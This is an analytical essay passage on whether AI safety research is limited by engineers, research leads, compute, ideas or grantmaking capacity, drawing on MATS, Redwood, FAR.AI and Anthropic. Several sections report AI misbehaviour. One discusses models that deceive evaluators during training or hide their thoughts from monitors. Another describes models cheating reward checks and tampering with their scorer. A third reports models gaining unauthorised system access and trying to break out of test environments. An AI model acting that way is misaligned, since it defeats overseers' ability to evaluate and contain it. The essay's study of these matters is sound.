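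Kidd warned that the essay contained "a lot of hot takes", that he had less evidence for them than he would like, and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder. He also listed ChatGPT as a co-author. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, but the number of working researchers was growing by only 25% a year, which would make it about six times larger in that time. Tenfold growth would require about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%.

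His figures for mentor applications differ between the two versions of *AI safety undervalues founders*. In the version on the forum LessWrong, applications from mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and applications from participants even faster. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, the factors are 2.2 for mentors and 1.8 for participants. The number of would-be mentors is falling behind the number of would-be participants by the first set of figures, but catching up by the second.

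In the comments, Kidd said that MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. There could still be a shortage, because many applicants may lack experience or work on topics that MATS doesn't consider promising. But the scarce people are mentors who meet a particular standard, and the apparent shortage depends partly on who sets that standard.

Several readers objected to Kidd's call for more founders. An experienced researcher and mentor replied that founders constantly have to make difficult judgements with no mentor to rely on and often no clear sign when they are wrong. He generally recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, and struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. He also thought founding already had high status, and didn't want to promote it loudly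 to junior people.

Kidd answered that he hadn't been writing mainly for juniors, and agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. But he thought founders of training or advocacy groups could learn on the job. He also reminded the critic that when Kidd first invited him to mentor at MATS, the critic had published relatively few papers and had probably done little mentoring. Kidd now considered him one of the field's most impactful mentors. This suggests that a shortage of proven leads can persist partly because organisations hesitate to give unproven people responsibility, though one success doesn't show how often giving them responsibility works out.

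Another critic of *AI safety undervalues founders* worried that the new organisations could keep growing while their research did little good, whereas a business that sells a poor product eventually loses its customers. This critic wanted founders who had already shown, for example through their writing, that they understood the problem well. On that view, a rush of inexperienced founders would create jobs for engineers and more supervision for them, but might direct the work badly.

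### How much independent support there is

Much of the public case for a shortage of leads comes from Kidd and MATS. Kidd wrote the memo and the essay on founders, and edited both interview reports. 80,000 Hours based its list on a conversation with him, though it said his views matched what it was hearing from other, unnamed leaders. The list is therefore only partly independent evidence of a shortage.

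MATS also has a stake in the answer, and both interview reports ask readers for donations. Still, MATS has published findings that go against its interests. In 2024, its staff qualified the claim Kidd made a year earlier. In 2025, it reported complaints that three-month fellowships are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

Some further evidence comes from employers. *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review* cites two surveys of AI safety organisations, one by the people behind the review and one by a grantmaker. In both, employers had most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and senior people managers. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers struggled most to find people who could own and lead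 work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk.

These sources agree that experienced people are scarce, but they don't all describe a shortage of research leads. A chief operating officer can take over a lead's administrative work but won't choose better experiments. A researcher who works independently takes up little of a lead's time but may not want to supervise anyone. Training more research leads would help fill only some of these roles.

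The groups that publish this evidence are also closely connected. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports the views of 38 people running AI safety organisations. When asked how job seekers could improve their skills, they most often recommended BlueDot's courses, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. Leaders who recruit through these programmes may well judge the field's needs by the candidates they meet there.

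Anonymity may have made the 23 people MATS interviewed more candid, but MATS didn't say how many of them considered supervision their main limit, so it could have been eight or 20. Many of them were managers or research leads, who feel the pressure on their own time every day and may notice other shortages less.

Neither round measured how much more research a team completed after hiring a lead or a manager. A fairer test would follow teams of similar size, some that hired a manager and others that spent the same money on engineers. Outside researchers would judge what each team produced over the next two years.

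## The case that neither engineers nor leads are the limit

Jones wanted more engineers and Kidd wants more leads, but both expected more of the right people to produce more useful research. Some critics doubt this because they think the field has too few ideas that address the hard part of alignment, so extra staff would mostly add to work that doesn't address it. Other observers accept the ideas but think people are waiting for computing power, access to models, money or permission to hire.

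### Research that avoids the hard part

In March 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of MIRI commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal on how to get the best health advice from GPT-3. Yudkowsky thought the bigger problem was that GPT-3 plainly contained a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the model it was or how to make the model use it. He expected everyone to die if people understood a superhuman system no better than they understood GPT-3, so he was more hopeful about research into a model's internals than about methods that only trained it from outside.

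Hubinger also preferred research on the internals of language models, and he feared that Cotra's approach would lead to "a lot of useless product engineering". Getting a model to give good medical advice, for example, takes a lot of work that is specific to medicine. He would rather have people try to make GPT-3 answer truthfully in general, because they could then try many techniques quickly without having to produce something useful.

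If a team of five spends four-fifths of its time on medical details, it does one person's worth of alignment research, and hiring five more engineers would add only one more. If the original five chose a project that let them spend half their time on general methods, they would do two and a half people's worth without hiring anyone.

Both critics conceded a lot. Yudkowsky agreed that researchers should practise on today's models, and that companies seeking profit were unlikely to do this work unprompted. He also admired a 2020 OpenAI project, led by Christiano, that used people's judgements to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. He said that if a proposal that good couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy, he would write to other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it.

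Hubinger thought he and Cotra might agree if she had the Reddit project in mind. She also persuaded him that a call to "make GPT-3 honest" could lead people to work on mistakes that anyone can already spot, rather than on the interesting cases, where the model knows more than its supervisors.

The research that critics prefer also needs engineers. Yudkowsky said he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on the work of Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. Three years later, Anthropic's interpretability team depended on research engineers for *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A good idea may have to come before the hiring, but pursuing it can then create a shortage of engineers.

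### Results that only look good

A commenter on the published version of Cotra's post was harsher, expecting a project to be useless at best and harmful at worst if researchers judge it only by whether people approve of the model's answers. The commenter argued that such a project trains the model to look good to people, so its answers will impress investors and engineers even if they are wrong. If the commenter is right, more engineers would only produce misleading demonstrations faster.

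The commenter considered sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal, because experts can check whether the non-experts trained a model as good as theirs. The check only works if the experts don't help train the non-experts' model. Even so, the commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody would find a solution that worked across many subjects without a major conceptual advance.

The commenter compared this to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Still, the commenter expected sandwiching experiments to be valuable because even failed attempts might lead to new ideas.

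Cotra accepted the ban on expert data and agreed that looking good without being good was a major danger. But she thought people had put too little effort into the problem to know whether it was fairly easy or very hard. She also hoped that trying to solve it would produce the missing ideas as well as show that they were missing.

### Cotra's reply on deceptive systems

The critics' worry is most serious for a model that behaves well only because it knows it is in training. Cotra admitted that she hadn't designed her projects to catch such a model, and pointed out that few other researchers were working on the problem directly either. Only some of the theoretical work aimed at a lasting solution, and it was unclear whether it would succeed.

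She expected small cases of deception to appear before catastrophic ones. People experienced in working with large models could look for tasks where a model was especially likely to deceive them, and study the deception while the model was still too weak to do great harm. She also thought a significant fraction of the risk came from more ordinary failures, which her projects were better suited to finding.

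Yudkowsky replied that some knowledge of what a system was thinking might at least provide "a couple of warning lights". He imagined that the lights would go out once a system was clever enough to hide its thoughts from the researchers' tools, and he feared that competing companies would ignore any warnings they got. He also wanted researchers to list the conditions of an experiment that might not hold later. For example, non-experts might successfully supervise a model that understands little about human psychology, but the same method could fail with one that knows how to manipulate them.

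An engineer can run the experiment without knowing which of these conditions matter. Yudkowsky's demand therefore supports Kidd's view that engineers need someone with a worked-out account of the danger. It also implies that a lead with a poor account could keep many people busy on work that achieves little.

### Experiments as tests of ideas

Cotra thought that experimenters could also help by testing ideas theorists had already proposed. Much theoretical work sought a method that would be safe even if models learned in the worst possible way. She thought such a method might not exist, but that a less demanding one might work given how models actually learn, which researchers can only find out by studying them. Hubinger agreed that Christiano's theoretical work was probably attempting the impossible, but thought people would learn a lot from finding out how much of it was possible.

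Yudkowsky remarked that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well. He therefore wanted funders to describe a problem precisely and leave the solution open, rather than pay people to carry out a funder's favourite idea. His remark can also show how ideas and engineers work together. If each idea has an independent chance *p* of working and engineers test *n* ideas, then

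chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each idea has a one-in-20 chance of working, testing 10 ideas gives a 40% chance of at least one success. Twice as many engineers could test 20, which raises the chance to 64%. Better ideas, each with a one-in-10 chance, would raise it to 65% with only 10 tests. But if none of the ideas addresses the hard part, none has any chance of working, and extra engineers don't help. In practice, researchers also learn from failed tests, so the chance that each idea works may change.

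A reader of the 2024 interview report by yams and colleagues raised a milder objection. If 100 people already work on interpretability, they have probably taken most of the easy projects, so each additional Iterator will achieve less. One of the report's co-authors replied that the field had a massive backlog of experiments and that the number would have to be far higher than 100 for this to be a problem. He or she compared alignment to a period in physics when, in a line attributed to Paul Dirac, second-rate physicists could do first-rate work. The backlog is good evidence that newcomers would have something to do, but the critics object that much of this work doesn't matter enough.

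MATS partly came round to the critics' view in its 2025 interview report. It suggested that training people who set new agendas might do more for the field as a whole than training more people for existing ones, even though employers were mostly asking for Iterators. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, but it came from a programme that mainly trains people to work on existing agendas.

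### How far people can replace computing power

A team with a good idea and an engineer ready to test it may still have to wait for computing power (compute). Hiring more people can help such a team if they get more out of the compute it already has. They might plan experiments more carefully, drop weak ones before running them, or learn from a small model what the team would otherwise have tested on a large one. But if every idea eventually needs a large experiment that nobody can shrink, the new people will have to wait for compute too.

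Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here, it is the percentage by which a company minimizing its costs raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Economists call the inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one. If it is zero, the company needs them in a fixed ratio, just as each project in the invented field needed one engineer and a quarter of a lead.

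Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* to find out whether AI systems that do research could rapidly speed up AI progress without more compute. They used 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that people and compute are strong substitutes.

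Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version of their model. A realistic test of a new idea needs more compute as a company's best AI model grows, so they counted how many experiments near that AI model's size a company could afford. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

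The effect of hiring can be worked out for an invented company that starts with one unit of research compute, *K*, and one unit of researchers' labour, *L*. If both matter equally, Whitfill and Wu's formula becomes

research effort = (½*K*ʳ + ½*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity.

With compute fixed, the company's research effort changes as follows:

| Elasticity | Effort with twice the researchers | Effort with 10 times the researchers |
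|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 times | 1.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.89 | 1.40 times | 2.9 times |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 4.6 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the company can never double its effort by hiring alone. But doubling its staff once gives almost as large a gain at an elasticity of 0.5 as at 2.58. A funder considering a modest expansion would therefore mainly need to know whether the elasticity is close to zero. The value matters much more to someone who, like Kidd, wants the field to grow 10 or 100 times larger.

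Whitfill and Wu also got the 0.89 in the table from their first model, by calculating the price of compute differently. They described the results as qualitatively similar, although the change turns people and compute from substitutes into complements.

Their data also have serious gaps. The head counts include product and operations staff. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that each company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. An error in that fraction would matter little if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed much over time, both main estimates could be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

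A common compromise is to assume an elasticity of one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this for research in general, and gives researchers' work a weight of 0.7 because labour makes up about 70% of R&D spending. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise research effort by 62%. But AI companies spend heavily on compute, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. With a weight of one-third, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by only 26%.

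The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves compute for experiments out of its model, but notes that compute could be a strong complement to researchers' work, so that having too little of it could hold back AI progress.

### Compute and model access for alignment researchers

These estimates concern AI research in general, and alignment projects vary widely in how much compute they need. Sending 1,000 test requests to an existing model takes far less compute than training a large model many times to compare ways of supervising it. A team that tests existing models could probably add engineers without buying much more compute, but that might not be true of a team that trains large ones.

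Company-wide figures don't show how much compute safety teams get. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. They say it isn't clear what those experiments were, and ask companies to publish their spending by research area. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute to the Superalignment team was unusual because it gave a number, but it doesn't show how much the team actually used.

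Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that the total number of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies two- to threefold. Compute per employee may therefore be rising, but this helps a safety team only if the company gives it a share of that compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to report staff by seniority and to list researchers separately from engineers. Without those figures, economists have to treat everyone as one kind of labour. A high elasticity would therefore suggest that more people could make better use of the same compute, but it wouldn't show whether those people should be engineers or leads.

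Outside researchers may also lack access to the models. Cotra's projects involved further training of large existing models, the larger the better. In 2021, she said this work had only recently become possible, and mostly at AI companies. Someone who can only send a model text and read its replies can test its behavior but can't do the work Yudkowsky and Hubinger wanted, which requires looking inside the model. Researchers can study models that anyone may download, though what they find may not hold for a company's most capable model.

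Some of the people MATS interviewed in 2025 recommended giving fellows shared computing clusters and access to the large codebases behind AI models, so that they could practise working on shared software and learn to navigate code of that size. This would help with a shortage of people as well as a shortage of equipment, because some skills are hard to learn without the equipment. But the recommendation was about preparing people for jobs, so it doesn't show how often outside researchers have to abandon projects for lack of compute.

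### Posts that companies don't approve

The MATS interviews showed that head-count rules can stop large organisations from hiring even when they have the capacity. MATS didn't name these organisations or say how many there were, and it presented them as exceptions to the more common shortage of supervisors.

When a company caps the number of posts on its safety team, training more engineers or leads doesn't make the team larger, though better candidates might still improve its work. Suppose a team has three leads who can each direct four engineers, but the company has approved only eight engineering posts. The leads could direct four more people. A well-trained newcomer can only take a post that another engineer would have filled, and a fourth lead would add to the unused capacity for supervision.

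A donor can't easily fix this either, since the company decides how many people it employs. The rule may also reflect the company's priorities more than scarcity, because executives who wanted more safety research could approve more posts. A donor could instead pay for posts at a nonprofit, but researchers there might not have the same access to models.

### Money waiting for someone to give it away

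Jobs at nonprofits depend heavily on grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He had recently left the governance and policy team at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He called the figure a low-confidence estimate that had taken him 20 minutes, and thought a broader definition would give 70 to 90.

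These grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion in 2026, which would be about $17 million to $33 million each. At Coefficient Giving, he had regularly seen proposals rejected or left waiting mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though they might well have deserved funding. Staff also had promising ideas for new projects that they never seriously explored.

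Hazell could imagine money or ideas becoming the limit one day, but thought the field was far from that point. This contradicts the critics who think good ideas are missing, though he was applying a different standard. A grantmaker can find many proposals worth their cost even if none of them meets Yudkowsky's standard, which is keeping people alive once AI systems surpass humans. Hazell worked on governance and policy, so he had less direct experience of technical proposals.

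Coefficient Giving made the same case in its May 2026 hiring post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The organisation expected to give about $1 billion to AI projects that year from its main funding partner alone. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. If the organisation hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

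The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to choose grants worth millions of dollars. If their decisions were good, he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving found it so hard to spend its money.

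The hiring post gave several reasons why good organisations might still lack money. Some wanted to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some were waiting for review, and others could do useful things with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient Giving's funding standard. Most of the new staff's time would go to planning new projects and finding people to run them, which takes much longer than assessing applications. Some of the money is therefore unspent because staff lack time, and some because of the standard Coefficient Giving chose.

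Another commenter doubted that the field needed many more grantmakers. The commenter assumed, extrapolating from McAleese's estimates, that there were 1,400 people in AI safety of all kinds and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If the average organisation had 10 people, each grantmaker would cover fewer than three organisations. The commenter added that many people at companies and government bodies didn't need grants at all.

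A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work in the field with funding. The commenter still suspected that some grantmakers should move into direct work, given how much money was available. Nobody in the exchange had data on how many good projects a typical grantmaker turned away for lack of time, which would have been more useful than the ratio.

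Hiring grantmakers also runs into the problem Kidd described for researchers. According to the hiring post, Coefficient Giving had successfully hired people straight from university, but could take only so many before it needed more experienced managers. Funders have still grown quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size in the same period.

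Most of this evidence comes from funders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that its section on grantmaking relies heavily on posts by Coefficient Giving's staff. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend, but it also discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer. The funders do know how many proposals they leave unread, however, and Coefficient Giving extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

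More grantmakers wouldn't remove the need for research leads. Coefficient Giving wanted to start dozens of new projects, and acknowledged in its hiring post that a lack of available founders was also holding it back. The post's author thought grantmakers with more time could find some of these founders outside their usual networks, and said much of the organisation's success with new projects had come from doing so.

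## What happened when general engineers joined alignment work

Cotra and Jones both expected a good engineer to learn alignment work within months, and several organisations have since put engineers to work on it. Redwood Research taught newcomers machine learning and built a research team with few senior scientists. The Fund for Alignment Research lent engineers to established researchers, and large AI companies moved engineers from other teams.

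### Redwood's bootcamp and its research team

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, began working on alignment in 2021. Late that year it offered 20 places on a machine learning bootcamp and got about 500 applications. It made room for 30 people but still turned away 94% of the applicants, telling them that many had seemed very promising and competent.

The bootcamp ran in January 2022 with 28 participants. A few months later, Redwood reported in *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for alignment* that several of them were working full-time on alignment. It also announced about 40 places for a second round in August. The job outcomes are encouraging, but the bootcamp turned down 94% of applicants, and those it accepted might have found jobs in the field anyway.

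Redwood's programmes also helped other groups. A member of ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities, said in 2023 that Redwood's programmes and applicant lists were its largest source of staff, having produced three employees and two people on trial. This person had friends at Redwood, but the hires are a matter of fact. ARENA, a later bootcamp, based its curriculum partly on Redwood's and aimed to give participants at least 240 hours of study, or six full working weeks.

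Some readers of Jones's essay wanted to organise a remote version for the people Redwood had rejected. One thought that supervision from Redwood would be helpful but not crucial, and that finding an organiser would be the hard part. This fits Kidd's view that teaching machine learning takes little of scarce alignment researchers' time.

Redwood's own research was less successful. In one early project, the team tried to build a language model system that never wrote a passage in which someone got injured. They used adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that make a system fail and then training it on those failures. In September 2022, Redwood staff wrote that they had fallen well short of their goal. The system still failed on randomly chosen text that nobody had designed to trick it.

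A lack of engineering skill was probably not the reason. When Redwood launched, Cotra praised its experience and competence in software engineering and in managing engineers. In March 2023, a group of outside critics argued that Redwood lacked senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, and its chief technology officer had three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine learning research.

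The critics thought a team that knew the earlier research would have expected Redwood's project to fail. Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make AI systems resist hostile inputs. On a standard test, even the most resistant image classifiers got fewer than half of the images right after barely visible changes, and Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem. The critics didn't object to the choice of problem, but they thought more reading and more advice from specialists might have given the team a new approach or led it to change course sooner.

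One of Redwood's part-time advisers, a machine learning professor, replied that any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight, and that people had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood should have started with the simplest case instead of taking on two hard goals at once: defending against every possible input, and using a definition of injury that depended on human judgement.

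The adviser also defended the chief technology officer, whom he considered a stronger researcher than most people with doctorates in machine learning. He thought the officer was weaker at experiments, but had improved a lot within a year and would do best alongside a good experimenter or with more practice. Some of the critics changed their minds about the officer after reading this. His career suggests that an engineer can become a capable researcher without a doctorate in machine learning, though he was not new to alignment, having spent two years as a researcher at MIRI.

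Redwood then turned to interpretability and temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its methods. The critics heard that many of the newcomers' projects failed because they had too little guidance. The critics also estimated that Redwood had spent 25 to 30% of its money on expanding projects before it had an agenda it was confident in.

The research team had 15 people at its peak, including some on a trial basis, and 10 by the time the critics wrote. Around 10 had left, some in layoffs. Kidd blamed the departures partly on a failure to train or hire research managers. The critics mostly blamed two changes of direction, and several people lost their jobs each time. They thought more senior researchers could have prevented the disruption. They also described burnout and sudden dismissals, which better scientific judgement alone wouldn't have prevented.

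These explanations call for different hires. A good manager could have coached the junior staff and noticed that people were exhausted, but might not have known that adversarial training had a poor record. A senior scientist might have known that, and the critics estimated that one would cost $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Redwood had received about $14 million for its own work. If that covered two years, a senior scientist would have cost at most about 4% of the annual budget. But the critics also thought hardly anyone had experience in both alignment and machine learning, so Redwood might have struggled to hire one even with enough money.

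The critics admired some of Redwood's work, including a paper that traced how a language model carries out a simple task. But they considered the paper no better than two others, one mostly by two independent researchers and the other by two doctoral students, and admitted that they had chosen the best examples they could find outside Redwood. Much of Redwood's research was unpublished, although some of the critics' reviewers had seen it and thought the published work was generally better. The case is good evidence that a team with plenty of engineering skill can still be short of scientific experience, but it can't show what Redwood would have achieved with different staff.

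### The Fund for Alignment Research

The Fund for Alignment Research, founded in 2022, avoided part of this problem by starting with the researchers. Its leaders were Ethan Perez, MATS's example of an Iterator, and the doctoral students Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no organisation to hire them through. Talented people who wanted to work on AI safety couldn't find a first job in it.

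The Fund for Alignment Research called its solution "a technical team as a service." It would recruit, train and manage the engineers, and researchers could use them for free at first. If too many researchers asked for help, the fund would choose the agendas it thought most promising. It began with the four leaders' agendas and was trying the arrangement with two university labs. Its partners had an established track record, according to *Operations Manager* (2022), one of the fund's job advertisements.

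The first engineers could choose among three kinds of work, each on a problem that a researcher had already picked. They could write reliable standard versions of algorithms that learn from human feedback, so that researchers could compare new methods with them. They could build text datasets and train language models on people's written comments. Or they could search for weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human.

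Engineers earned $50 to $100 an hour on contracts of 6 to 12 months. Cotra had estimated that a software engineer would need about that long to start contributing, so a complete beginner's contract could have ended before they became useful. The fund looked for two or three people with significant experience in software engineering or in applying machine learning.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $425,800 to the fund so that Perez could hire and supervise four engineers for projects on misalignment in language models. That comes to about $106,000 per engineer, including equipment. At the fund's advertised rates, a full-time engineer working 2,000 hours a year would cost $100,000 to $200,000, so the money would have lasted about six months to a year. Unlike a bootcamp, this arrangement gave each engineer a supervisor from the start.

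The fund's early work went well by the usual academic measures. Under its new name, FAR.AI, it reported 13 academic papers by December 2023, about a year and a half after it began. *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) lists flaws in superhuman Go programs among the year's main results, along with algorithms that need less data to learn what people value. Both grew out of topics the fund had planned to assign to its first engineers. But outside collaborators worked on many of the projects, and a list of papers doesn't show which parts the engineers did.

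By then, however, FAR.AI was doing most of its research in-house, while still working with outside researchers. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it called itself an incubator that tries many research directions and expands the most promising. It said it wanted to help start more agendas, but its researchers and engineers had too little time.

FAR.AI didn't explain the change there, but in its first year a board member had reported a fair amount of demand from researchers and said the organisation might eventually bring some or all of the research leads in-house. So the move doesn't show that lending out engineers had failed. FAR.AI now had to find its own leads, while the original fund could rely on people who already had posts elsewhere.

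FAR.AI's hiring plans changed too. It had five technical staff and wanted to hire up to five more within a year. It was still open to junior applicants, but it particularly wanted senior research engineers or research scientists with their own new agenda. It had secured only enough money to add one or two people comfortably, so funding could have limited its growth before a shortage of either kind of candidate did.

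AE Studio, a machine learning consultancy with 160 staff, has tried something similar. It started out building technology for corporate clients and now spends some of its profits on alignment research. *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, a job advertisement for the firm, names Anthropic, Redwood and MATS among its partners and says leading machine learning conferences have published the firm's research. AE Studio had skilled technical staff before it took up alignment, and it has also worked with established researchers. These are a recruiter's claims, though, and publication doesn't show how much the work helped with alignment.

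### Research and implementation at large AI companies

The people MATS interviewed in 2025 said that large AI companies mostly fill safety implementation jobs, as opposed to research jobs, with engineers they already employ.

Suppose a researcher finds that an extra training step cuts harmful answers on a test from 4% to 1%, but also lowers the model's score on coding problems from 70 to 64. An engineer can keep adjusting the step, retraining the model and checking both numbers until the coding score recovers and harmful answers stay rare. This could take great skill, because the change has to work inside a huge system that many other teams are also changing. But the engineer can see whether each attempt worked without having to decide whether the test measures the right kind of harm.

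This supports the case for engineers in implementation, since the companies are entrusting safety work that affects every user to people who came to build products. But the case it supports is narrower than the one Jones made, because the work calls for senior engineers with years in the industry. It isn't an obvious opening for a recent graduate who has finished a bootcamp, or even for a good engineer from another company who has never seen the code.

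For research posts, the same hiring pattern is evidence that engineers are not the main shortage. A company with a large engineering staff could move more engineers into safety research if its safety teams lacked only engineering skill. The interviewees called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Another possible explanation is that executives prefer to keep their best engineers on products that make money.

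Research posts still require engineering. The interviewees wanted people who could navigate large codebases and judge how long a piece of code would have to last, since a script for one afternoon's experiment can be cruder than code that 20 colleagues will use for a year. Jones had also said that Anthropic drew no firm line between researchers and engineers. The companies may have become more specialised since 2021, or may differ from one another, and MATS didn't say which companies it was describing.

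An outsider may find it easier to get a research post than an implementation post. The companies can consider fellows for safety research who have a useful speciality, such as testing language models, or a strong commitment to the company's mission. Experienced product engineers who already work at the company are better placed than outsiders for implementation posts.

### Anthropic's reassigned engineers

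In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that moved engineers on a much larger scale. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left their usual work on training models to help with security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

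Anthropic's security team led the effort. It thought the risks were growing faster than the company's defences, because staff were using AI agents on a large scale and well-resourced attackers might want to steal the company's newest model. As part of this work, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to its models or customer data. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and made internal services check each other's identity before exchanging data.

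Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. Most teams had met them by early summer, a few months after the effort began. Product engineers can evidently do useful security work soon after switching to it, at least when specialists have set the goals and someone can check the result. But Anthropic wrote the criteria itself and didn't publish them, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they were.

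The 150 engineers were making the company's computers and data safer, not doing alignment research. Good security can stop someone from stealing a model or keep an AI agent inside its test environment, but it doesn't show why the agent tried to get out or how to train one that wouldn't. A count of new alignment researchers in 2026 should therefore exclude these engineers.

Anthropic acknowledged that its spring effort had also missed evaluations, especially those run by others. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, while an outside company was running security tests in an environment that should have had no internet connection but did. Anthropic said its internal security hadn't contributed to the incidents. The engineers could have met all their goals and still missed evaluations, because other people had decided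 which systems needed attention.

Anthropic has since moved more people, this time partly into alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the change in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Tahiti Infos reported in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

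The first dozens of people came mainly from the teams that train and run Anthropic's models, so most probably knew far more about machine learning than a typical product engineer. The later group included some senior technical team leaders. They could reduce the demand on existing alignment leads, though someone who led a model-training team may still need time to learn which alignment questions matter. Mathur doesn't report how many people went to alignment rather than security.

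The clearest result so far is again in security. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He linked the number to what AI tools were finding across the industry, so it doesn't measure what the reassigned staff achieved. Any effect on alignment will probably take longer to show and be harder to count.

### Where engineering ends and research judgement begins

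Some alignment problems are faults in software. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. If the program has a flaw, the model may learn to cheat, for example by passing the program's check without solving the problem. Anthropic has found that flawed tasks contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

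By spring 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also found that mistakes in its software had caused some training runs to train a model on its own written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide its thinking. In April, separately from the security reassignment, it froze changes to the tasks for about a month to deal with these problems. The teams responsible for quality and monitoring rebuilt the software, while the people who had built the tasks tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use and put them back only after fixing them.

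Good engineers could do much of this work without setting an alignment agenda, but some steps took more judgement. When an automated monitor flagged a suspicious task, a person had to decide whether the warning was real. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings and left flawed tasks in training too long. A reviewer can fully understand the code and still not see how a model might exploit it.

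Someone also had to find out whether the flaws mattered beyond the tasks. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then put it in simulated situations. The model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated computer systems and tampered with the program that scored it. The researchers also ran the security simulations on several public models and on the same model before this training, and none behaved as badly. An engineer could have built the simulations, but a researcher had to think of the comparison that linked the cheating to the wider misbehaviour.

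In these cases, engineers successfully took over work when someone else had set the goal and they could check the result. They repaired training tasks, strengthened security and built safety methods into products. FAR.AI also planned to have its engineers write standard algorithms and test Go-playing programs for researchers. It published results in both areas, but its reports don't identify the engineers' contributions.

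Leads and other senior researchers still mostly chose the problems, judged whether an approach was worth continuing, and worked out what surprising results meant. Redwood had trouble with these decisions even though its staff could write good software. Some engineers do learn to make them, as Redwood's chief technology officer seems to have done, but it took him years of research and help from more experienced people.

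## How many people one research lead can supervise

Each lead in the invented field could direct four engineers, but that number was arbitrary. The real limit depends on how leads divide their time between running their own experiments and supervising other people's, and on how much of the supervision someone else can do.

### Dividing a lead's week

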